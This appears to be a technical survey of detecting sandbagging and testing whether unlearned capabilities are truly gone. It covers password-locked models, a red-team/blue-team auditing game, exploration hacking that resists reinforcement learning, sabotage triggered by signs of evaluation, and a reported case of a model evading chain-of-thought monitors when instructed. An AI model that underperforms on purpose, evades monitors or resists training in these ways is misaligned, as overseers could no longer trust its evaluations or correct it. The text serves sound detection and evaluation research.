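*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes the most thorough public test of sandbagging detection, a game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team tried to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks. Each team had three or four people.

Two of the five models were sandbaggers, which the red team had password-locked so that they underperformed unless the input contained a secret password. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one task. The other three models were benign, and their scores could not fall more than 5 percentage points below those of the models they were made from. The red team could give any model odd habits to confuse the blue team.

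The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which it could read answers, try different prompts and examine activations. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also fine-tune the models. To win, it had to do all of the following:

- give each sandbagger a probability of at least 90% of being one
- give each benign model a probability of at most 50%
- support every accusation with evidence that the referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for clarity

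The table shows the probabilities of sandbagging that the blue team gave.

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

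The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling every model benign. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably overstated its confidence because the rules required a probability of at least 90% for a sandbagger. Even so, its report after the first phase recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy.

Even the team's correct verdict that Oak was sandbagging was based partly on a mistake. The team gave a 75% probability that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking exercises, where it was, and a 92% probability for a set of reasoning problems on which it was not sandbagging.

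### Reading answers and changing prompts

The red team made Cedar by training Llama-3.3-70B to match the next-token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter model. This is close to the perfect imitation in the equation above. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, both Cedar and the small model counted the trombones as one item. With the password, Cedar gave the right answer. Cedar imitated the small model on the test tasks even though the red team had not trained it on any of them.

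The blue team read samples of Cedar's answers by hand and used AI agents to search for implausible mistakes, but found nothing suspicious. The same methods raised false alarms about benign models. One agent flagged Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% on a science test as suspiciously close to half. Yew was a copy of the team's small trusted reference model, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to perform better, so it took Yew's failures as signs of sandbagging.

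These methods had worked better in an easier practice game. The red team had made one of its two sandbaggers by training it on the answers of another model that was told to underperform. This sandbagger made obviously deliberate mistakes, and the blue team caught it. The blue team also became moderately suspicious of the other sandbagger and accused none of the benign models.

In the main game, the blue team also tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. It hoped an unusual prompt would raise a sandbagger's score much more than a benign model's. But Cedar improved less than some benign models, and different benign models responded to different prompts. The passwords would have been almost impossible to guess. Oak's, for example, was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the list of available tools.

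### Probes for deception

A probe reads the model's activations, so it doesn't depend on the answers looking suspicious. The blue team told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, gave it true and false statements, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The team then applied this probe during the tests. In the institute's earlier work, *White box control at UK AISI update on sandbagging*, such probes had performed consistently well on models told to sandbag, while monitors that read the models' reasoning seemed to get worse as the tasks got harder.

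Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many tasks. After the game, the researchers found that these scores were higher when Cedar was sandbagging than when it had the password, even after controlling for whether its answers were correct. The probes would have improved the blue team's predictions in the first phase, but the team did not trust them enough to rely on them.

The blue team had some reason to doubt the probes. As the red team had expected, double negatives set them off in both Baobab and Oak. The blue team could see the cause but could not correct for it. Maple's scores also looked high because the blue team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. They no longer looked high when researchers later used a larger, more varied set.

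Oak's probe failed completely. The blue team had checked each probe by telling the model to underperform and seeing whether the probe's scores rose. Oak's scores did not rise, so the team ignored the probe instead of treating its results as evidence of honesty. This check is useful in real audits because it gives some idea of how well a probe can detect underperformance in the model being audited, although a model may represent an instruction to underperform differently from a trained habit of underperforming.

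The red team was not allowed to train its models directly against the probes, so a developer who could do so might defeat the probes more thoroughly.

### Training on one demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team took a question a model had struggled with, fine-tuned the model on a single correct answer written by Claude Opus 4, and measured its score on the whole task. The team trained for many rounds and kept the version that improved most. This raised Cedar's scores above the ones it got with the password, and the team correctly concluded that Cedar was sandbagging.

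The team ran out of time to do the same for the hacking exercises. It trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement on the hacking exercises and changed its verdict on Oak to benign. Researchers later found that one demonstration of a hacking exercise would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Training on a different task worked for Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not for Oak. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not raise either sandbagger's score.

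Benign models sometimes improved too. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on the science test by 10 points, so the blue team kept suspecting it. The trusted reference model also gained 10 points on some of the reasoning problems. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the demonstrated moves. The size of an improvement is also a poor measure of sandbagging. Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 from its password, so the other 22 must have come from something else.

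These false alarms matter less for a claim that a model lacks a capability than for the question of whether the model, or its developer, is being deceptive. If one demonstration raises a benign model's score by 10 points, and the model has not just copied the answer, its first score understated what it could do with very little help. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the test task before measuring dangerous capabilities, without first trying to establish whether the models are sandbagging. This requires correct demonstrations of the dangerous task and permission to fine-tune the model, which many outside evaluators do not have.

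### How far the game's results apply

The red team trained sandbagging directly into its models, as a malicious developer might. A model that began to sandbag on its own might have to reason about when to do so, and its written reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. Taylor and Bloom, who wrote a commentary on the game, suspect that Cedar and Oak had little understanding that they were sandbagging, which would make them harder to catch by questioning. But password-locked models may respond to training more easily than a model that sandbags to protect a goal of its own.

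Taylor and Bloom also point out that a password-locked model is structurally the same as a benign model that does better with an unusual prompt. The game's requirements distinguished the two only by how the red team had made the models.

Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model, and all the tasks had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, counting the practice game, and one blue team are too few to estimate detection rates. Even if the blue team had caught both sandbaggers in the main game, its true detection rate could have been as low as 22% at 95% confidence (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Its false positive rate could have been as high as 63% if it had cleared all three benign models. By the rule of three, a method would have to catch about 60 sandbaggers without a miss to show that its detection rate is at least 95%.

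### Asking the model

Other researchers later questioned the game's models in *Did you lie?* (2026). Cedar wrongly denied being locked with a password. Some ordinary models made the opposite error. Llama-3.3-70B, from which the red team had made Cedar and Oak, wrongly accused itself of sandbagging on 3 of 11 questions, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so on 6. Three other ordinary models never did. A confession from Cedar or Oak could therefore be a habit inherited from Llama-3.3-70B.

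*Introspection Adapters* (2026) adds a small set of trained weights that make a model describe what it learned in fine-tuning. With these weights, the two sandbaggers from the main game reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for models trained to misbehave in other ways. One such report would raise a 50% probability of sandbagging to 68%, and a response without one would lower it to 44%. The sandbaggers did not describe their actual sandbagging behaviour, and two models are too few to show how well the method would work on others.

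### Adding noise to the weights

Another test adds random noise to a model's weights. This would normally lower the score of a model that isn't deliberately underperforming. If a mechanism is making the model underperform and is more fragile than the skill it hides, the noise may disrupt the mechanism first and raise the score. Cacioli cites earlier work in which noise revealed hidden capabilities this way.

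Adding noise worked less well on the models from the auditing game. Taylor and Bloom report that it sometimes raised scores on tasks where these models were sandbagging, but unreliably and by much less than in models that were only prompted to underperform. The method also took a surprising amount of computation. With great effort, it might have nearly matched the results of training on one demonstration, though with false positives.

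Testers must usually try many strengths and random draws of noise, which makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an honest model has a true accuracy of 50% with or without noise. On 100 questions, it would score 60 or more about 2.8% of the time by luck. If testers tried 20 noise settings and the results were independent, the chance of at least one such score would be 44%. Testers should repeat any promising setting on new questions and try the same settings on models known to be honest.

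### Consistency and patterns of mistakes

*Same Question, Different Lies* (2026) presents a test that needs only black-box access. A model that cannot answer a question tends to fail in the same way each time, whereas a model that is deliberately underperforming has to choose how to fail each time, and its choices may be inconsistent. The tester asks each question in several wordings and converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average distance between the embeddings measures how inconsistent the answers are.

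Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues report in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* that this kind of test caught 67% of sandbagging at a false positive rate of 5%. If the probability of sandbagging were 50% before the test, a positive result would raise it to 93% and a null result would lower it to 26%. That is one of the better results for a black-box method, but it probably would not hold for a model like Cedar. A model that answers each wording with the same probabilities as a weaker model will be just as consistent as the weaker model.

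Lin and colleagues also show how easily researchers can overestimate a detector. Their classifiers, trained on the embeddings of honest and deceptive text, caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and sandbagging answers came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model, because the classifiers had learned to recognise which model wrote the text. In another method, a trusted model rated how suspicious each answer looked, but it tended to rate wrong answers as suspicious, so its ratings were little use for telling a weak model from one pretending to be weak.

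*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) looks at which questions a model gets wrong. Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. A model that fails many easy questions but answers hard ones correctly does not fit this pattern. At a false positive rate of 10%, a test for this kind of mismatch caught at least 90% of cases in which prompts told models to fail selectively. When the prompts told them to do worse on everything, it caught only 35%, because the results often looked like those of a less able model.

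Comparing the model's estimated ability with its earlier results caught 84% of these uniform cases. The median change in ability was 1.69, enough to lower the probability of a correct answer from 50% to 16%. Together, the two tests caught 94% to 97% of sandbagging. However, the comparison requires an earlier, honest score from the same model. Testers examining a new model do not have one, and a model that has always sandbagged would show no change.

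Researchers measured most of these rates on sandbaggers that did not adapt to the detector. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that a detector that caught a fixed sandbagger failed once the sandbagger was retrained to avoid it.

### Sandbagging in system cards

Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what risks they found. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring "surfaced no instances of sandbagging". On 1 September, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. The summary reports that the company's monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging".

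This wording is careful because it covers only what the monitoring found, not whether the models ever sandbag. But the finding is still a null result, and its value depends on how often the monitoring would catch a model that was sandbagging. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

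OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, describes a more direct test of monitoring. OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and found that it could sandbag on evaluations without being detected. This is evidence about how well the monitors detect sandbagging, but it does not show that the model sandbags without being told to. OpenAI stresses that the finding comes largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the card to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

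Sandbagging could invalidate only some of the conclusions in these cards. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and a model cannot reach such a threshold by underperforming. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. That conclusion could be wrong if the model deliberately underperformed on the tests behind it.

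## Fine-tuning tests for suppressed capabilities

To find out whether a model lacks a skill or is suppressing it, testers can train the model a little and see how fast its score rises. Getting a model to use a skill it already has usually takes much less training than teaching it the skill from scratch. Testers can use this check on a model that may be sandbagging or on one whose developer says it has unlearned the skill.

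To judge what counts as fast, testers need a control, a model that never had the capability, and must train it in the same way. If S(N) is a model's score after training on N examples, then:

recovery(N) = S_suspect(N) − S_control(N)

If the scores of the suspect model and the comparison model rise together, the training is teaching the skill. If the suspect model's score rises much sooner, the model probably had the skill already. Testers also need to measure the test's power by trying it on models known to have a hidden skill.

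### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models with known hidden skills. They trained each one to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the strong behaviour without the password.

Fine-tuning on a single correct answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a maths problem. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, required a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information.

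Training on demonstrations from one locked subject usually restored performance on the others, even when each subject had its own password. But training on a subject that wasn't locked was not very effective. Taylor and colleagues found much the same with Oak in the auditing game.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Fine-tuning on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised scores above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below the hidden level, however many answers the researchers used. This makes the most capable models harder to test, because people may be unable to write good demonstrations of a skill that exceeds human ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say this finding also weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

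These models learned to hide their skills in a short final stage of training, which may make the locks unusually easy to undo. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models on a toy task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations, though still few.

### When the model never tries a good answer

Testers without demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the attempts that score well. This works only if some attempts succeed. Greenblatt and colleagues used one method that generated 32,000 answers, 640 in each of 50 rounds. If the model never improves, that many attempts would produce about 32 successes at a success rate of one in 1,000, but at one in a million there is a 97% chance of getting none.

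Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden coding ability, but it did worse on maths, where the locked model imitated a weak model that was very bad at the problems. It recovered nothing from a model locked to produce random text. Fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations before reinforcement learning often led to high scores in fewer steps.

A model could take advantage of this weakness by deliberately avoiding good answers during training. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, study this possibility. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model answers each question several times, and training compares each answer's reward with the others:

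advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training reinforces answers with a positive advantage. If every answer gets the same reward, none has an advantage, so the model learns nothing from the rewards.

Jang and colleagues made the model Qwen3-14B underperform in several ways, then tried to restore its ability with reinforcement learning. They took their biology questions from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge.

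| How the model underperformed | Task | Result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction in its prompt | Graphics-processor code | Recovered within 100 steps |
| Trained to score badly | Graphics-processor code | Stayed low for over 500 steps |
| Trained to choose any wrong answer | Biology | Rose from 25% to over 50% |
| Trained to choose the shortest answer | Biology | No improvement |
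| Trained for 40 steps to write faulty code during evaluations | General coding | Recovered substantially |
| Trained for 180 steps to do the same | General coding | Little improvement |

A model that always picks the shortest option produces little variation for training to use. This rule was hard to train away even when the model followed it only 80% of the time, but the model that chose any wrong answer recovered despite following its rule 95% of the time.

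The models that wrote faulty code did so when they were given a line that loads Inspect, the AI Security Institute's evaluation software. They passed about 65% of the test cases without that line and 20% with it. Another model answered biology questions using a search tool and sabotaged its own searches when a tag marked the question as part of an evaluation. Reinforcement learning improved its answers to untagged questions but worsened its answers to tagged ones, even though it rewarded correct answers to both.

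Fine-tuning on demonstrations quickly removed the locks triggered by signs of an evaluation. Ten steps raised the biology model's accuracy on tagged questions from 80% to 98%, and about 100 steps restored the more strongly locked coding model's performance. The coding demonstrations came from a much smaller model, but Jang and colleagues kept only the good ones, which may explain why the demonstrations worked better than Llama 7B's answers had in the earlier study.

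Testers should therefore be slow to conclude that a capability is absent when reinforcement learning fails to improve a model. Jang and colleagues checked that the same training improved an unlocked model, which rules out a broken training set-up. But success with a model that explores freely is weak evidence that the test would work on one that resists. It is unclear how likely ordinary models are to resist. Jang and colleagues found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about suppressing exploration if they know enough about their training, but did not test whether those models could sustain the suppression through a real training run.

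### Restoring a skill by editing activations

Testers with white-box access can sometimes restore a hidden skill without training. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) propose that sandbagging happens in two stages. In their model, early layers encode the intention to sandbag as a position along one direction in the residual stream, and a later layer uses that position to select an answer.

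To find the direction v, Tan and colleagues subtract the model's average activations when it sandbags from its average activations when it answers honestly. While the model is sandbagging, they then edit the activations h at one layer:

h → h + (t − h·v)v

Here t is the average position along v when the model is honest. The edit should work only between the last layer that writes the intention and the first that determines the answer. If the edit comes earlier, a subsequent layer can write the intention back, and if it comes later, the answer is already determined.

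They tested this on 48 sandbagging models made from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A single edit restored at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of the 33 models that sandbagged because of a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and the median recovery was 96%. The edit failed on all 15 models made by circuit breaking, which retrains many layers at once to alter their activations, so no single layer holds the intention separately from the answer.

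A second method takes the internal record that a password leaves in the model's attention and copies it into a run without the password. This restored the full capability in all 30 password-locked models, including the 15 made by circuit breaking. However, Tan and colleagues prove that the method is equivalent to putting the password in the prompt, so the true password was guaranteed to work. Some wrong passwords in the same format worked equally well, which is more surprising and suggests that an auditor may not need the exact password.

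Both methods need an example of the model behaving honestly, so an auditor who doesn't know what makes a suspect model behave honestly cannot calculate the edit. Tan and colleagues leave that case to future work. The edits are therefore more useful for explaining a known lock than for showing that an unfamiliar model has no lock.

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) describe a method that does not need the password. They compare a model told to answer honestly with the same model told to underperform, and identify which attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) become less connected to related heads. They then train small adjustments to those heads. The table shows the accuracy they recovered from two password-locked versions of the Mistral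 model.

| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39% | 21% |
| Adjusting selected heads | 52% | 52% |

Fine-tuning did badly here, and putting examples in the prompt did about as well as the new method or better. Fine-tuning may have done badly because the researchers used too few demonstrations. They report results with as few as four, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning results can also vary between runs. When Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, which was underperforming because of a prompt, its accuracy on science questions averaged 77% over five runs, with a spread of 32 points. Testers should therefore try several methods, repeat each and report the best score. They should search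 just as hard for the control's best score so that the comparison doesn't favour the suspect model.

### Relearning removed facts

Testing whether a model has really unlearned something is harder, because fine-tuning on the removed facts may simply teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this by testing the model on facts that the fine-tuning leaves out:

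1. Choose facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The fine-tuning gives the model no information about the held-out facts. If it can suddenly answer questions about them, the answers must still have been in its weights. The standard for removal is strict:

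I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If unlearning has truly removed the year the World Health Organization was founded, it should be impossible to tell from the model's weights whether the answer was 1948 or 1949.

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. They fine-tuned the unlearned model and the original model in the same way, then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts by the original's. The three unlearning methods they tried had mostly hidden facts learned in the main training run instead of removing them. For those facts, this ratio was at least 88% for all three methods, as long as the unlearning did little damage to the model's other knowledge.

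This ratio does not correct for guessing. Suppose the original model gets 70% of four-option questions right. A model that knew nothing would get 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean that about 81% of the original model's knowledge, measured as accuracy above chance, had survived. The correction is too small to change the conclusion here, but it would matter for a method with a reported recovery rate of 40%.

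To check that the fine-tuning was not teaching the held-out facts, Deeb and Roger made up random birthdays for fictional people and fine-tuned a model that had never seen them on some of these birthdays. Its accuracy on the rest never exceeded 31.2%. They also taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied the unlearning methods. Two of the three methods now had recovery rates below 35%, so a developer that tests unlearning on recently added facts may overestimate how well it works on older knowledge.

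A model could still pass the test by hiding each fact separately, so that recovering some would not reveal the others. Deeb and Roger tried a version of this by making a model hide some people's birthdays but not others'. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. They caution that hiding facts in a more scattered way might still defeat the test.

### Other ways to misread a recovery

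Several studies from 2024 found that unlearning was easy to reverse. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (June 2024) tested unlearned models by training them on data that did not directly contain the answers. Doshi and Stickland reported in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (November 2024) that training on unrelated data could restore almost all of the original performance. They also found that rewording a question or adding five examples to the prompt could raise accuracy more than tenfold.

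A verifier who relies on prompts may wrongly conclude that a model's knowledge is gone. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes an unlearned six-billion-parameter model that scored almost zero on the removed material, even with reworded questions or jailbreaks. After relearning, it scored 78.2%, compared with about 78.9% before the unlearning.

But fine-tuning can also teach a model new knowledge, which evaluators may mistake for suppressed knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that some tests add new information during fine-tuning, and that their results depend on the format of the training data. Testing the model on facts left out of the fine-tuning data prevents the most obvious form of this error. To measure how much of the error remains, evaluators can run the same fine-tuning on a control model that was never taught those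 facts.

Damage to a model's general ability can also make a relearning test misleading. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one badly damaged model regained 17 percentage points on the removed material after fine-tuning, while its general accuracy rose from 26% to 55%. The training had partly repaired the whole model instead of restoring particular knowledge. Three other badly damaged models regained at most about one point because their general ability did not recover. Testers therefore need to track general ability during relearning. Among models that still worked, those that seemed to have forgotten the most before the test tended to recover the most during it.

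### Distillation and filtering

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that even perfect behaviour does not prove that a capability has been removed. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the control's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the control learned it. No test of outputs could have predicted this, because the models differed only in their weights.

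Another model, trained from random starting weights to copy the oracle, relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. This suggested a way to improve unlearning. The developer first suppresses the capability with an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a new model to imitate the suppressed model's outputs, a process called distillation. The new model learns the suppressed model's behaviour but acquires little of its hidden capability.

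Distilling into a completely new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing them by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

N is random noise and β sets its scale. As α rises from 0 to 1, less of the old model remains, so the unlearning is harder to reverse but the model takes more computation to repair. At the strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining takes. The method required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

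Those results come from small models trained on languages and arithmetic. On the WMDP benchmark, the method made the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model more resistant to relearning, but general knowledge scores fell by almost 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training.

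A developer can instead remove the material before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard for open-weight models. Lee and colleagues' oracle, a model that had never trained on Korean, supports the idea on a small scale because it was slow to learn the language. But they argue that filtering precisely enough is impractical for the huge datasets used to train large models.

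### Removing the hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied this approach to a very large model. According to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), it announced the restrictions when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion parameters. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training. Moonshot compared the result with a version trained without those cuts, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

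| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the hacking material removed | 81% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Even a true statement that Moonshot had excluded cyberattack material from training could leave a buyer knowing little about whether the model can hack. Moonshot did not claim that the model was unable to hack, and it published the scores.

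The skill probably survived for two reasons. Exploiting a software flaw mostly requires reading code, working out how it fails and testing ideas, all of which a model can learn from ordinary programming data. K3.1 Pro was also made by training K3 much further, so it would have kept whatever hacking knowledge K3 had unless Moonshot removed that as well.

Deeb and Roger's test would not settle how much hacking ability is left, because it needs facts that are independent of one another. They point out that it does not cover capabilities such as coding, where practice on some problems helps with others. A suitable control model would also be hard to find, because it would have to be as good as K3.1 Pro at programming but unable to hack. The two skills overlap so much that such a model may not exist.

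### Claims with a budget

Testers can still make a useful claim by stating how hard they tried. The general form is "not recovered with N examples and C compute". For Deeb and Roger's kind of test, a full version might read:

"We fine-tuned the model on 628 of the removed facts, for six passes at each of six learning rates. Its accuracy on 157 other removed facts never rose more than 10 percentage points above that of a model that had never learned them."

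This tells the reader what the testers trained on, how many settings they tried and what they compared the result with. The margin follows from the number of questions. If each of two models gets about 30% of n questions right, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n)

With 157 questions, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the test could miss a smaller recovery. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 4,000 questions.

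*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports results in this form. The researchers trained an unlearned model on two of five removed topics and tested it on the other three. It answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. This is much less recovery than the 88% rates of 2024, though the tests differ. With only 60 questions, the true accuracy after 1,000 steps could be as high as about 25%, and the results do not show what would happen after 10,000. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's split to evaluate newer methods, which should make such claims easier to compare.

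The fine-tuning budget should depend on who might try to restore the capability. Testing an eight-billion-parameter model with 1,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each takes about 4 × 10^17 operations, or 16 minutes on one AI chip at the speed assumed earlier. Passing this test would give little assurance if the weights were public, because almost anyone could fine-tune the model for longer. It would give more assurance if the model were available only through the developer's service, where the developer can limit how much fine-tuning customers do.

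A control model that was never taught the skill matters less to a government worried about misuse, because the skill is equally dangerous whether an hour of fine-tuning recovered it or taught it for the first time.
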